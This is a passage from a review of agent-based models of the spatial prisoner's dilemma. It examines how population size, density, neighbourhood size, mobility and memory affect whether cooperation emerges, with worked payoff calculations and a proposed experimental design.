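Wolfe and Plotkin then varied b/c and the spread of learning speeds in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With 10 agents, a small to intermediate share of runs reached cooperation across much of the range they tried. With 1,000 agents, these two parameters almost completely determined the outcome, and a sharp boundary separated the combinations that produced defection from those that produced generous tit-for-tat. Small populations are less predictable because ten agents drawn at random may include several strong reciprocators or none, whereas a thousand nearly always include about the expected share.

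A larger population made outcomes more predictable here, but not more cooperative overall. With a low b/c, a population of 1,000 was almost certain to defect, while a population of 10 with the same settings had some chance of cooperating by luck.

One result in the study favours larger groups more directly. When all agents learned at the same speed but their adjustments contained a little random noise, a population reached something close to generous tit-for-tat, while two noisy learners alone still ended up defecting. Wolfe and Plotkin also cite McAvoy and colleagues, who found that two learners usually fail to cooperate fully, while a large population can succeed even though any two of its members seldom meet. This suggests that rare meetings don't necessarily prevent cooperation, at least among agents that learn gradually from their payoffs.

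### More places for a first cluster

In the well-mixed model of Nowak and colleagues, the number of reciprocators needed for a takeover rises in proportion to the population. This is not true on a grid, where the score of a block of four cooperators depends at first only on the few cells around it. Starting a cluster is therefore just as hard on a larger grid, but there are more places where one could start.

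Suppose a grid is made of separate patches, each with a 1% chance of producing a lasting cluster. With k patches, the chance of at least one cluster is 1 − 0.99^k, which is about 10% for 10 patches, 63% for 100 and over 99.9% for 1,000.

*The topological issues of cooperation* (Kuperman and Risau-Gusman, 2011) uses the same kind of formula for a square grid with four neighbours. If a fraction p of the agents start as cooperators, a two-by-two square contains only cooperators with probability p⁴, and a grid of N cells contains at least one such square with probability about 1 − (1 − p⁴)^N. In this game R = 1, P = 0 and S = 1 − T. Each cooperator in an isolated square earns 4 − 2T and each defector beside it earns T, so the square grows when T is below 4/3.

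When 10% of agents start as cooperators, the formula gives a 10% chance of at least one square on a grid of 1,000 cells, 63% on 10,000 and almost 100% on 100,000. When half start as cooperators, one square in 16 qualifies, so a grid of 1,000 cells has about 60. This fits the results of Kuperman and Risau-Gusman, who saw no dependence on size between 1,000 and 10,000 agents. In their runs, populations that began with half cooperators always kept some. Some of those that began with 10% lost every cooperator, while the rest ended with shares of cooperators much like those in the runs that began with half.

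*Cooperation in regular lattices* (2022) also distinguishes whether cooperation survives from how far it spreads. Its simulations place one cluster of cooperators in a population of defectors, with 1,000 runs for each cluster size. Cluster size affected how often cooperation survived, but whenever it survived on a grid with four neighbours, cooperators settled at about 54% of the population, the same share as in runs that began with half the agents cooperating at random. A larger grid should therefore raise the chance that cooperation survives without raising the share of cooperators when it does.

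This holds only if a cluster can grow. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, examined what happens when it can't. He ran the copy-the-best model 1,000 times at each temptation level on a full 100 by 100 grid with eight neighbours, with R = 1 and P = S = 0. Half the agents started as cooperators. The average share of cooperators was 43% at T = 1.60, 21% at T = 1.65 and 0.02% at T = 1.67.

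The drop comes from the payoffs at the edge of a three-by-three block of cooperators. The cooperator in the middle earns 8, those in the middle of each side earn 5 and those at the corners earn 3. The best-placed defector outside touches three cooperators and earns 3T. When T is below 5/3, that defector earns less than 5, so it copies a cooperator and the block expands. When T is between 5/3 and 8/3, the defector keeps defecting, but every cooperator in the block touches the middle one, which earns more than any defector nearby, so the block neither grows nor shrinks. In Segovia-Martin's runs above 5/3, the only lasting clusters were rectangles at least three cells on each side.

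These blocks are rare, although a 100 by 100 grid that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors contains about 20 three-by-three squares filled with cooperators. Almost all of these squares disappear in the first few rounds, because stray cooperators nearby raise the payoffs of the defectors bordering them. A share of 0.02% averages about two cooperators per run, and the smallest lasting block has nine, so at most about one run in four can have ended with a block.

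If one run in five ended with a block, and blocks formed independently in different places, a grid with ten times the area would contain at least one block about 90% of the time. Cooperators would still make up only 0.02% of its agents, so a larger population would make some cooperation much more likely without raising the share of agents who cooperate.

The same pattern appeared off the grid, when Segovia-Martin connected each of 10,000 agents to eight others at random and kept the links fixed. Once T exceeded about 1.5, cooperation survived mainly in "stars", where a cooperator's eight partners also cooperate. The central agent earns 8, so its partners keep copying it rather than any defector. When T was between 1.6 and 1.8, typically only two or three clusters survived in the whole network.

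### Repeated chances

A population that begins without lasting clusters can still form them later if agents sometimes change strategy at random. Helbing and Yu's outbreaks of cooperation, described earlier, began this way. With these random changes, the number of chances for a cluster to form each round is proportional to the number of agents.

In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026), agents can send each other a free signal of cooperative intent before playing a prisoner's dilemma, but need not honour it. On a grid of 2,500 agents with no random changes of strategy, most runs ended in almost universal defection or almost universal cooperation, which Song and colleagues attribute partly to the finite size of the population. Cooperation was highest on average when agents picked a random strategy about once in every 1,000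 updates.

When agents changed strategy at random only once in 100,000 updates, a population that started with universal defection stayed that way. At that rate, 2,500 agents produce about one random change every 40 rounds, or 750 over the whole run, while a million agents would produce 300,000. If one successful cluster of cooperators is enough for cooperation to spread, the larger population should leave universal defection much sooner, but Song and colleagues did not vary the population size to test this.

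In the well-mixed population, cooperation failed completely without random changes and rose only slightly with them. The extra attempts at cooperation in a larger population help only where a small group of cooperators can prosper before it becomes a sizable share of the population.

The same arithmetic applies to collapses, so a larger population is steadier only if local failures don't spread across the grid. Suppose each patch of a cooperative grid has a one in 100,000 chance per round of producing a defection that spreads everywhere. A collapse then happens about once in 10,000 rounds with 10 patches, and about once in 100 rounds with 1,000 patches.

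### How movement changes both arguments

Agents that never move keep the same four or eight neighbours however large the population is. Their chance of meeting again does not depend on N, so the argument about strangers does not apply to them.

Agents that wander meet any given partner less often on a larger grid. If two agents take random steps on a wrapped grid of A cells and no others block them, then over a long run each is equally likely to be anywhere relative to the other. Four of the A possible relative positions make them neighbours, so they are neighbours on average about once every A/4 steps. That is every 100 steps on a 20 by 20 grid and every 2,500 on a 100 by 100 grid. Over 2,000 steps, a randomly chosen pair spends on average about 20 steps as neighbours on the small grid and fewer than one on the large grid, while two stationary neighbours spend all 2,000 together.

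In the long run, a wandering agent is no more likely to meet a particular agent than it would be under random pairing. If a fraction d of the grid's A cells is full, the wandering agent has about 4d neighbours at a time and is next to any particular agent 4/A of the time. That agent therefore accounts for one in every dA of its meetings, and dA is the population, N.

The timing is different, however, because partners that have just separated are still close. They often meet again within a few steps, but if they don't, they may not meet for thousands of steps. The size of the grid affects only the long waits. Within five steps, for example, two agents can't travel far enough to meet around the other side of a 20 by 20 grid, so their chance of meeting again is exactly the same as on a 100 by 100 grid. Even on an infinite grid, two agents moving at random are certain to become neighbours again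 eventually, although the average wait is infinite.

Punishment that relies on partners meeting again soon should therefore hold up fairly well when agents wander slowly on a large grid, but fail when they jump to random empty cells. After a jump, the chance of landing beside a particular former partner is about 4/A, which is 1% on a 20 by 20 grid and 0.04% on a 100 by 100 grid.

Movement also affects whether a first cluster of cooperators can spread. Suppose each of 100 patches has a 1% chance of producing such a cluster. If clusters can't spread, one patch in a hundred cooperates on average, and adding patches only brings each run closer to that average. If a single cluster can spread to the whole grid, cooperation takes over in 63% of runs. Moving agents can help a successful cluster reach the rest of the grid by carrying its strategy across gaps that copying alone can't cross. They can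 spread defection in the same way, as fast movers did on the open plane.

Inaba and Akiyama varied both movement and population size in their model of agents that look for rich areas. With 500 to 16,000 agents on a grid of 80,000 cells, cooperation rose with population up to a point. They think this happened because cooperators could find one another more easily. Results with 32,000 agents were almost the same as with 16,000.

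The effect of mobility also depended on population size. When the rich areas stayed in place and there were fewer than about 8,000 agents, populations cooperated less if dissatisfied agents always tried to move than if they tried one time in ten. Agents that always tried to move reached the rich areas and had no need to cooperate, while those that tried less often stayed in poorer areas.

Above about 8,000 agents, the order reversed. The rich centre was already full, so additional agents had to live elsewhere. On the outskirts, even cooperating agents could not meet their thresholds. Fast movers could leave for the middle zone, where cooperation was enough, but slow movers were stuck on the outskirts.

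A second reversal involved only slow movers. With fewer than about 2,000 agents, they cooperated more when the rich areas stayed still, because constant shifts kept groups from forming. With more agents, cooperators met often enough to form groups despite the shifts, and slow movers cooperated more when the rich areas moved.

The grid stayed the same size as the population grew, so the share of occupied cells rose from 0.6% to 20%. These reversals could come from crowding as easily as from the number of agents.

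## Whether the number of agents, the density or the number of neighbours matters

A modeller who adds agents to a grid usually changes something else as well. Take agents in random cells, each playing the occupants of the four cells around it, and compare three populations:

| Grid | Agents | Density | Average number of neighbours | Agents with no neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by 20 | 60 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 52% |
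| 20 by 20 | 240 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3% |
| 40 by 40 | 240 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 52% |

Either of the larger populations could go by the name "four times the population", but only the crowded one gives each agent more neighbours.

Wandering agents meet old partners less often on a larger grid, and agents with the same mobility move less often on a crowded one. In Majeski and colleagues' runs, the population grows from 60 agents in a fixed area, so the number of agents, their density and their freedom to move all change during a single run.

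### When occupied cells join up

Density also determines whether agents form one connected group or many separate ones. Two agents are in the same group if a chain of neighbouring agents links them. On a very large grid, groups stay small until the density reaches the percolation threshold, above which one group extends across the whole grid. With four neighbours, the threshold is 0.592746 (Ziff, 2011, *Results for a critical threshold, the correction-to-scaling exponent and susceptibility amplitude ratio*). At a density of 0.15, the average agent belongs to a group of about two, counting itself, whether the grid has 400 cells or 4 million.

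On small grids, the chance that occupied cells link opposite sides rises gradually with density. *Exact Percolation Probability on the Square Lattice* (2021) gives a method for computing this chance exactly. For a 2 by 2 grid it can be worked out by hand. If each cell is occupied with probability p, the chance of a path from top to bottom is 2p² − p⁴, which is 4% at p = 0.15 and 58% at p = 0.593. The rise gets steeper around the threshold as the grid grows. So the 240 agents on the 20 by 20 grid, at a density of 0.6, will link opposite sides in some starting arrangements but not in others.

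The threshold also depends on which cells count as neighbours. If diagonal cells count, occupied cells connect the left and right edges of the grid unless a wall of empty cells, joined along their sides, runs from top to bottom. The threshold for eight neighbours is therefore 1 − 0.593, or about 0.407. *Lower limit of percolation threshold on a square lattice with complex neighborhoods* (2025) reports a threshold of 0.115 when each cell's neighbourhood includes the 36 nearest cells.

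How well agents are connected should matter for cooperation if they copy only their neighbours, because a successful strategy then can't spread beyond its connected group. In *If players are sparse social dilemmas are too*, Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2012) tested this with agents that never moved, on four kinds of lattice with some cells left empty. When copying was slightly noisy and the temptation to defect was close to the most that cooperators could withstand, cooperation peaked at a density a little above the percolation threshold. They argue that agents at this density have enough links to spread cooperation, while the gaps still keep defectors from reaching every cooperator.

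They attribute the small excess to the defectors, who occupy cells without helping cooperators to connect. But part of it arises because the thresholds they quote, such as 0.5 for the square grid, are for lattices that lose links between cells. The thresholds are higher for lattices that lose whole cells, as theirs do.

When Wang and colleagues had each agent work out its own best move instead of copying a neighbour, the peak disappeared and cooperation simply fell as density rose. The threshold therefore affects cooperation through the spread of strategies between neighbours.

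Movement can partly make up for low density, since a moving agent carries its strategy across gaps. In Vainstein and colleagues' move-then-copy runs, cooperators could take over at a density of about 0.24, less than half the threshold of 0.593. The threshold matters again when agents rarely move. In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025) let agents learn when to copy their best neighbour and when to move. Cooperation vanished at most densities, but a peak remained at low mobility, and the density at which it occurred got closer to 0.593 as agents moved less.

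*Percolation and cooperation with mobile agents* (Vainstein, Brito and Arenzon, 2014) modelled agents that move on a plane and take up space, so they can block one another. Cooperation did better when the network of contacts reached across the whole population. But defectors survived only if they formed such a network themselves. Isolated groups of defectors eventually died out, whatever their size.

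In the version of Mangold and colleagues' model where agents know only their own payoffs, the share of cooperators rises steadily as the grid empties. This share can be misleading on very sparse grids because it includes agents with no neighbours. At a density of 0.1, about two-thirds of agents have no neighbour. They earn nothing whatever they do and choose at random, so about half of them count as cooperators.

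### A hundred agents in three layouts

*Endogenous Neighborhood Selection and the Attainment of Cooperation* (Barr and Tassier, 2008) kept the number of agents and the density fixed and varied who plays whom. It placed 100 agents on 144 sites, a density of 0.69, with the sites arranged as a grid, a ring or a set of closed groups.

Each agent has a probability of cooperating, which starts at a random value between 0 and 1. In every round it plays each of its neighbours, choosing afresh each time. It then looks at one randomly chosen vacant site, plays imaginary games against the agents around it, and moves if its average payoff there would have been higher. In the runs without movement it skips this step. Finally it resets its probability of cooperating to

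p = (payoffs of the neighbours who cooperated) / (payoffs of all its neighbours),

where each neighbour's payoff is what it earned against this agent. The main payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. If an agent cooperated with four neighbours, two of whom cooperated and two defected, the cooperators earned 3 each and the defectors 4 each, so p = 6/14, or 0.43. If the agent had defected against all four, p would be 2/6. An evenly divided neighbourhood therefore pulls an agent towards defection. If all its neighbours do the same thing, the agent will do that thing next.

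Barr and Tassier ran each set-up 100 times. A run stopped when every agent had settled on always cooperating or always defecting, or, rarely, after 100,000 rounds.

On the 12 by 12 grid, whose edges did not wrap, cooperation was 0.00 without movement in every test. With eight neighbouring cells, movement raised it to 1.00 at T = 3.5, 0.97 at T = 4.0 and 0.58 at T = 4.5, but only to 0.03 at T = 5.0. With four neighbouring cells, movement raised it only to 0.12 at T = 3.01 and 0.04 at T = 3.20. The two sets of tests used different temptations, so the size of the difference is unknown, but its direction is clear because the four-cell grid did worse in a much milder dilemma.

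Barr and Tassier explain this partly by how much one defector lowers a cooperator's p. Suppose T = 4 and a defector arrives beside a cooperator whose other neighbours all cooperate. The cooperator's p falls to 21/25, or 0.84, if it has eight neighbours in all, and to 9/13, or 0.69, if it has four. A group of cooperators also has fewer neighbours to win over when each agent has only four. Percolation can't explain the difference, since a density of 0.69 is above the threshold for both neighbourhoods.

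On the ring, an agent's neighbours are the occupants of a set number of sites on either side of it. At T = 4, both with and without movement, cooperation was lowest at an intermediate neighbourhood size:

| Neighbouring sites | Average number of neighbours | Cooperation with movement | Cooperation without movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
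| 16 | 11.1 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 22.2 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

When each agent has two neighbouring sites, 100 agents placed at random on the ring form about 31 strings of about three agents each, and three agents can easily settle on cooperating. Larger neighbourhoods require more agents to agree. But Barr and Tassier think cooperation recovers in very large neighbourhoods because a pocket of cooperators there influences much of the ring at once.

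The recovery of cooperation may depend on the population being small. A neighbourhood of 32 sites holds about 22 agents, more than a fifth of the population. Barr and Tassier never changed the number of agents, so their results can't show whether cooperation recovers because an agent has 22 partners or because it plays against a fifth of the population. A ring of 1,440 sites with 1,000 agents would separate the two explanations.

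Movement had the opposite effect in closed groups, where an agent plays everyone in its own group and nobody else. To get any cooperation, Barr and Tassier had to make the dilemma much milder, so that defecting gained only 0.05 or 0.1 per game. At a gain of 0.05, movement lowered cooperation from 0.31 to 0.21 with 18 groups of eight sites, from 0.23 to 0.07 with 12 groups of 12, and from 0.07 to zero with eight groups of 18.

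An agent moves only to a site that would give it a higher payoff, which usually means joining a group with more cooperators than its own. It updates its probability of cooperating based on its old neighbours before it plays the new ones, so it usually arrives less cooperative than the group it joins. Suppose it defects on joining a closed group of five full cooperators. Each of the five now has four cooperating partners and one defector, and their probability of cooperating falls to about 0.80 at the same time. In the next round they are likely to see one another defect, which can reduce cooperation further. On a grid, the newcomer's neighbours also play agents that the newcomer doesn't, which keeps their behaviour close to what it was. Cooperation also can't spread out of a closed group, so a successful group doesn't make the others more cooperative.

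The study's most useful comparison is between these groups and the grid. With agents placed at random, an agent on the grid with eight neighbouring cells has 4.9 partners on average, because edge cells have fewer neighbours and some cells are empty. An agent in a closed group of eight sites has 4.8. The number of agents, the density and the average number of partners are practically the same in both layouts, yet movement produced near-universal cooperation in one and reduced cooperation in the other. Modellers therefore also have to control whether an agent's partners are partners of one another.

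### Changing the density

Gibbons, O'Riordan and Griffith (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in N-player Social Dilemmas*, varied density by placing 100 agents on wrapped grids of different sizes. Each agent is a cooperator or a defector for life and has inherited rules for whether to stay, follow, flee or move at random when it meets cooperators, defectors or both. After every 25 steps, copies of the top-scoring fifth of agents replace the bottom fifth and start in random cells.

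In the two-player version of the game, an agent plays each of its neighbours, up to eight, separately, with T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −0.5. In the group version, everyone within reach plays one game, in which each cooperator pays 3 to produce 5, which the group shares equally. On the most crowded grids, defectors won nearly every run of both versions. On the sparsest, cooperators won just over half the runs of the two-player version and 80% of the runs of the group version.

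In the group game, density changes the incentives as well as how many neighbours an agent has. With one neighbour, a cooperator loses 0.5 after getting back its own share, and its neighbour gains 2.5. With four neighbours, it loses 2 and each neighbour gains 1. Cooperating therefore gets harder as the neighbourhood fills, even if the proportion of defectors stays the same.

*The Impact of Environmental and Evolutionary Factors on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Gibbons, Griffith and O'Riordan, 2019) used the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 on grids from 20 to 60 cells a side, giving densities from 0.25 down to 0.03. Over a wide range of generation lengths and replacement rates, cooperation was rare on the densest grids, while cooperators won almost every run on the sparsest. Where cooperators won, they had usually evolved to follow other cooperators and flee defectors, and a sparse grid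 gave them the time and room to do so. But with long generations and a low replacement rate, defectors won at any density.

Gibbons and colleagues then placed offspring beside their parents instead of in random cells. Cooperators won nearly every run under most settings, and density made almost no difference. With this placement, clusters grow as their members reproduce, so cooperators have less need of empty space to find each other. The advantage of sparse grids in the earlier runs therefore depended on offspring starting among strangers.

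Ichinose, Satotani and Nagatani (2018), in *Network flow of mobile agents enhances the evolution of cooperation*, found that medium density is best for cooperation. Their agents live on a 71 by 71 lattice where each cell has four neighbours. At each step, one agent considers either moving to a neighbouring empty cell or copying a random neighbour. With T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5, cooperation was highest at a density of around 0.5 when agents considered moving in nine steps out of ten.

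They explain the peak by "flow", the density multiplied by the average rate of movement. Cooperation was highest at a flow between 0.10 and 0.15. On a crowded lattice, agents cannot get away from defectors because they are stuck when all four cells around them are full. If agents are placed at random, this happens 6% of the time at a density of 0.5, 41% at 0.8 and 81% at 0.95. With too much flow, movement breaks up clusters. Their rule makes this likely, because an agent that considers moving does so with probability (T − π)/(2T − 1), where π is its average payoff. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators still moves a quarter of the times it considers moving, while a defector surrounded by cooperators never moves.

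The number of neighbours doesn't explain why the optimum density is 0.5 when Gibbons and colleagues' results favour sparse grids. At a density of 0.5 with four neighbouring cells, an agent has two neighbours on average. It also has two on the 20 by 20 grid of the 2019 study, where the density is 0.25 and eight cells count, but there defectors nearly always won. The difference is more likely due to how strategies spread. In Gibbons and colleagues' model, successful agents from anywhere on the grid replace unsuccessful ones, so a strategy can spread without a chain of neighbours. In Ichinose and colleagues' model, a strategy needs such a chain, and their best density is not far below the percolation threshold.

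Two features limit what the 2018 result shows. First, copying depended very weakly on payoffs. An agent copied a neighbour whose average payoff was a full unit higher only 52.5% of the time, and Buesser and colleagues' simulations, described earlier, suggest that movement helps cooperation most when copying depends this weakly on payoffs. Second, the lattice always had 5,041 cells, so the number of agents rose with density, from about 500 at a density of 0.1 to about 4,000 at 0.8.

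The studies of random movement already described also found that cooperation does best at intermediate crowding. Vainstein and colleagues found this on a grid when agents copied before moving, and *Effects of mobility in a population of Prisoner's Dilemma players* found it on an open plane. There is no single best density across all the studies, and their models differ too much for an average of the best densities to be meaningful.

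### Changing the number of neighbours

On a full grid without movement, density stays at 1, so the effect of the number of neighbours can be separated from that of density. Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli (2004) also varied the size of the grid in *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, so their study comes closest to comparing the effects of the number of agents and the number of neighbours.

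In their game agents choose how much to invest in a partner. An investment I costs the investor 0.7I and gives the partner 8(1 − e^(−I)). Two partners would do best by each investing about 2.4, but an agent always does better by investing less, so in a well-mixed population investment falls to zero. On the grid, agents copy the investment of their highest-scoring neighbour, with occasional small random changes. Average investment on a 70 by 70 grid depended on how far an agent's neighbourhood reached:

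| Reach in cells | Number of neighbours | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | about 1.05 |
| 2 | 24 | about the same |
| 3 | 48 | about 0.85 |
| 4 | 80 | about 0.6 |
| 5 | 120 | about 0.04 |

Larger grids gave similar averages, and cooperation collapsed at the same reach. The number of agents did change the size of the fluctuations. On a 30 by 30 grid with a reach of 4, cooperation was sustainable on average, but investment swung so widely that it often hit zero. At least here, the collapse depends on how many neighbours an agent has, not on what fraction of the population they make up.

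Agents in that study played and copied over the same distance. When Ifti and colleagues let the two distances differ by a whole cell, cooperation collapsed even in neighbourhoods that had supported it. Researchers who enlarge the neighbourhood for playing but not for copying could therefore mistake the effect of this mismatch for an effect of neighbourhood size.

Szabó and Szolnoki (2008), in *Cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with two types of players*, describe two opposing effects of adding neighbours. On regular lattices, more neighbours generally benefit defectors. But if some players are better than others at passing on their strategies, this difference helps cooperation, and it helps more in larger neighbourhoods. They therefore compared 4, 8 and 24 neighbours.

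The result is different when agents learn for themselves. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) put 2,500 agents on a full 50 by 50 grid and gave each between 1 and 12 neighbours. In Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, each agent keeps a table rating how well cooperating and defecting have worked, with a separate row for each possible number of cooperating neighbours. It usually takes the higher-rated action in its current row, tries a random one 1% of the time, and updates the table after each round. The dilemma was mild, with T = 1.1, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.1.

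Cooperation peaked at about three neighbours. With one neighbour, agents almost always defected and cooperated only in random tries. With three, some agents learned to cooperate when others did, for about six rounds at a time, though defection remained more common. With 12, agents kept switching and cooperated for about one round at a time.

Ku and colleagues attribute the decline to agents having too much to learn. An agent with three neighbours has a table of eight entries, and one with 12 neighbours has 26. Agents so rarely have many cooperating neighbours that they never learn what to do in that situation. Raising the learning rate, so that each experience counts for more, helped agents with many neighbours and hurt those with few, as this explanation predicts. Cooperation also peaked at four neighbours on a network where some agents have far more links than others. But when agents were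 less patient, giving future payoffs a weight of 0.7 or less per round instead of 0.9, cooperation was negligible at every neighbourhood size.

A medium-sized neighbourhood was best for these stationary learners and worst for Barr and Tassier's imitators on a ring. On a grid, going from four neighbouring cells to eight greatly helped imitators that could move. The effect of an extra neighbour depends on how agents use the information, so these results don't establish a general rule about the number of neighbours.

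### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies varied the number of agents, the density and the number of neighbours separately while agents moved. Barr and Tassier fixed the number of agents and the density. Gibbons and colleagues fixed the number of agents, and Ichinose and colleagues fixed the area of the grid. The grids used by Ifti and colleagues and by Ku and colleagues had no empty cells for agents to move into.

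A single set of runs could do it, with these numbers of agents:

| Grid | Density 0.15 | Density 0.3 | Density 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by 20 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| 40 by 40 | 240 | 480 | 960 |
| 80 by 80 | 960 | 1,920 | 3,840 |

Within each column, the number of agents varies while the density stays fixed. Comparing the two entries of 240, or the two of 960, shows the effect of density at a fixed number of agents. Running the outer columns with four neighbouring cells and again with eight shows the effect of neighbourhood size at both of those densities.

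The middle column, with eight neighbouring cells and a density of 0.3, helps separate the effect of density from that of the number of partners. An agent there has 2.4 neighbours on average, the same as at a density of 0.6 with four neighbouring cells. But 0.3 is below the percolation threshold for eight neighbouring cells, while 0.6 is just above the threshold for four. If cooperation differs between these two cases, the average number of partners can't be the reason, and the most likely explanation is how connected the agents are or how freely they can move.

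That makes 15 layouts, each of which needs runs with no movement, random movement and conditional movement, for 45 conditions in all. For random movement, the modeller should keep the rate of actual moves the same at every density. Agents that pick a direction at random need a mobility of about 0.12 at a density of 0.15, 0.14 at 0.3 and 0.25 at 0.6 to move once every ten rounds on average. Clustering will change these figures, so the program has to record actual moves. Scores should be averages per game, because sums favour agents with more neighbours. Each condition needs at least 100 runs, with results shown for each run.

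If Ifti and colleagues' finding also holds for agents that move, the averages will differ between columns, and going down a column will mostly reduce the variation between runs. The number of agents is most likely to have an effect of its own when agents wander and remember their partners, because their chance of meeting again depends on the area of the grid.

The same method would show whether crowding or the number of agents causes the reversal in Inaba and Akiyama's model, where highly mobile agents began to cooperate more than less mobile ones at about 8,000 agents on 80,000 cells. An experiment could halve the number of cells, shrink the rich areas in proportion and add agents again. A reversal at about 4,000 agents would suggest that crowding is the cause, while one still at about 8,000 would suggest that it is the number of agents.

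## Whether memory and learning rules change the effect of movement

Vainstein and colleagues' agents remember nothing, Majeski and colleagues' agents remember one round with each partner, and agents in other studies learn by trial and error. These differences may explain some of the disagreement about movement. They cannot explain all of it, because Vainstein and colleagues got opposite results from the same memoryless agents by changing whether the agents moved before or after copying.

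### Tit-for-tat players that drift

In Ferrière and Michod's model, tit-for-tat players and permanent defectors live along a line of small cells, two to a cell. At fixed intervals, the two players in each cell play one round. Between rounds, every player drifts a random distance that depends on its mobility, and the same two play again only if both survive and end up in the same cell.

The tit-for-tat players start as a small cluster among defectors. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had argued that such clusters invade easily, because their members outscore the average defector in the whole population. Ferrière and Michod object that the defectors who matter are the ones beside the cluster, who earn more than average by exploiting it. Using a result by Hutson and Vickers, they find that the cluster spreads as a travelling wave when

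(gain against tit-for-tat) / (loss against defectors) > (m_T/m_D)^0.61.

The gain is how much more a tit-for-tat player earns than a defector when both face tit-for-tat players. The loss is how much less it earns when both face defectors. The mobilities of the two types are m_T and m_D. With the standard payoffs and a chance δ of meeting the same partner next time, the gain is 3 − (5 − 4δ) = 4δ − 2 and the loss is 1 − δ. The δ that an invasion needs then depends on who moves more:

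| Mobility of tit-for-tat players relative to defectors | δ needed for invasion |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.53 |
| Half | 0.57 |
| Equal | 0.60 |
| Double | 0.64 |
| Ten times | 0.75 |

Ferrière and Michod find that tit-for-tat can invade only if the defectors' mobility is above a threshold and the invaders are about as mobile as the defectors or somewhat more so. The formula above, taken alone, implies that reciprocators should move less than defectors, but this result also accounts for how movement changes δ and who meets whom.

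Their earlier paper, *Invading wave of cooperation in a spatial iterated prisoner's dilemma* (1995), gives two reasons. Movement makes it less dangerous for a tit-for-tat player to move ahead of the cluster, and it helps the cluster neutralise defectors that get inside. In the 1996 model, retaliation is also most likely when mobility is substantial. By contrast, any movement makes retaliation less likely in the simple calculation, which assumes that separated partners never meet again.

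Reciprocators that never move can invade too. Nakamaru, Matsuda and Iwasa (1997), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population*, randomly filled a ring of 500 sites with tit-for-tat players and permanent defectors. Each agent played the repeated game with its two neighbours, and agents with higher scores died less often. When an agent died, a copy of a random neighbour took its site. Defectors always took over when δ was below 0.6, and tit-for-tat always took over when it was above 0.6, whether tit-for-tat players made up 10% or 90% of the starting population. In a well-mixed population at δ = 0.8, tit-for-tat players would need to make up more than 14% of the starting population to take over.

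The 0.6 threshold comes from comparing payoffs at the border between the two types. The last tit-for-tat player in a row earns 3/(1 − δ) from the tit-for-tat player behind it and δ/(1 − δ) from the defector in front. That defector earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ) from the tit-for-tat player and 1/(1 − δ) from the defector behind it. The tit-for-tat player earns more when 2/(1 − δ) > 5, or δ > 0.6. Ferrière and Michod's formula gives the same value when both types are equally mobile, because it is based on the same comparison.

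Tit-for-tat needs mobility in Ferrière and Michod's model but not in Nakamaru and colleagues'. In Ferrière and Michod's equations, a strategy can grow only where it is already present, so it reaches new sites only if its players move there. On Nakamaru and colleagues' ring, copies spread it from site to site. The need for mobility therefore comes at least partly from how strategies spread, and it may not apply to grid models in which agents copy their neighbours.

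Nakamaru and colleagues also tested a two-dimensional grid with eight neighbours per site, where the results fell between those of the ring and the well-mixed population. They found that fixed positions help reciprocators by letting them cluster, but also reward spite. A defector that lowers its neighbour's score makes that neighbour die sooner, and a copy of the defector may then take the empty site.

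### Stirring a grid of long games

Mixing can favour reciprocators when each pair plays many rounds before anyone moves. *Diffusion and pattern formation in spatial games* (Champagne-Ruel, Zakaib-Bernier and Charbonneau, 2024) simulated a 128 by 128 grid filled with equal numbers of tit-for-tat players, permanent cooperators and permanent defectors. In each cycle, agents played 2,000 rounds with each of their eight neighbours, then copied the highest-scoring neighbour if it had outscored them. Agents also swapped places with adjacent agents, at rates from once in 10,000 cycles to 100 times a cycle, and sometimes cooperated when they meant to defect, or the reverse.

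These mistakes produced a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one mistaken defection starts a run of retaliation, so permanent cooperators slowly replace tit-for-tat players. Defectors quickly replace the permanent cooperators, and groups of tit-for-tat players gradually replace the defectors.

With mistakes in 1% of moves and almost no swapping, small clusters of permanent cooperators survived inside rings of defectors. As swapping became more frequent, the patches grew to about the size of the grid. Champagne-Ruel and colleagues conclude that patterns on this scale favour cooperation. With still more swapping, tit-for-tat took over completely.

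Memoryless agents would all defect in a well-mixed population. Here, however, a defector gains 5 in the first round against a tit-for-tat player and then plays 1,999 more rounds with the same partner. Without mistakes or permanent cooperators, tit-for-tat outscores defection in a well-mixed population once about one agent in 4,000 plays it.

The effect also depended on which players moved. When tit-for-tat players swapped 1,000 times as often as permanent cooperators, tit-for-tat took over at much lower swapping rates than when the ratio was reversed. Mobile permanent cooperators tended to help defectors instead. Changing the defectors' swapping rate made no distinctive difference, whereas in the rover models mobile defectors are the main threat. A rover leaves after one betrayal, but here nobody can leave until the game is over. When players made mistakes in roughly 10% of moves or more,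 frequent swapping by tit-for-tat players helped defectors.

The final takeover may depend on the size of the grid. A strategy can die out by chance when patches are as large as the whole grid. On a much larger grid, the same swapping might leave many patches at different stages of the cycle. Champagne-Ruel and colleagues chose 128 by 128 cells to make chance extinctions rare, but they did not compare grid sizes.

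Remembering more than one round can also help reciprocators. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds that longer memory promotes cooperation in games that never end. In games that may stop after any round, the memory length that best supports cooperation depends on the chance of continuing. Movement ends games early, so it should change how much a long memory helps.

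### Agents that learn from their own payoffs

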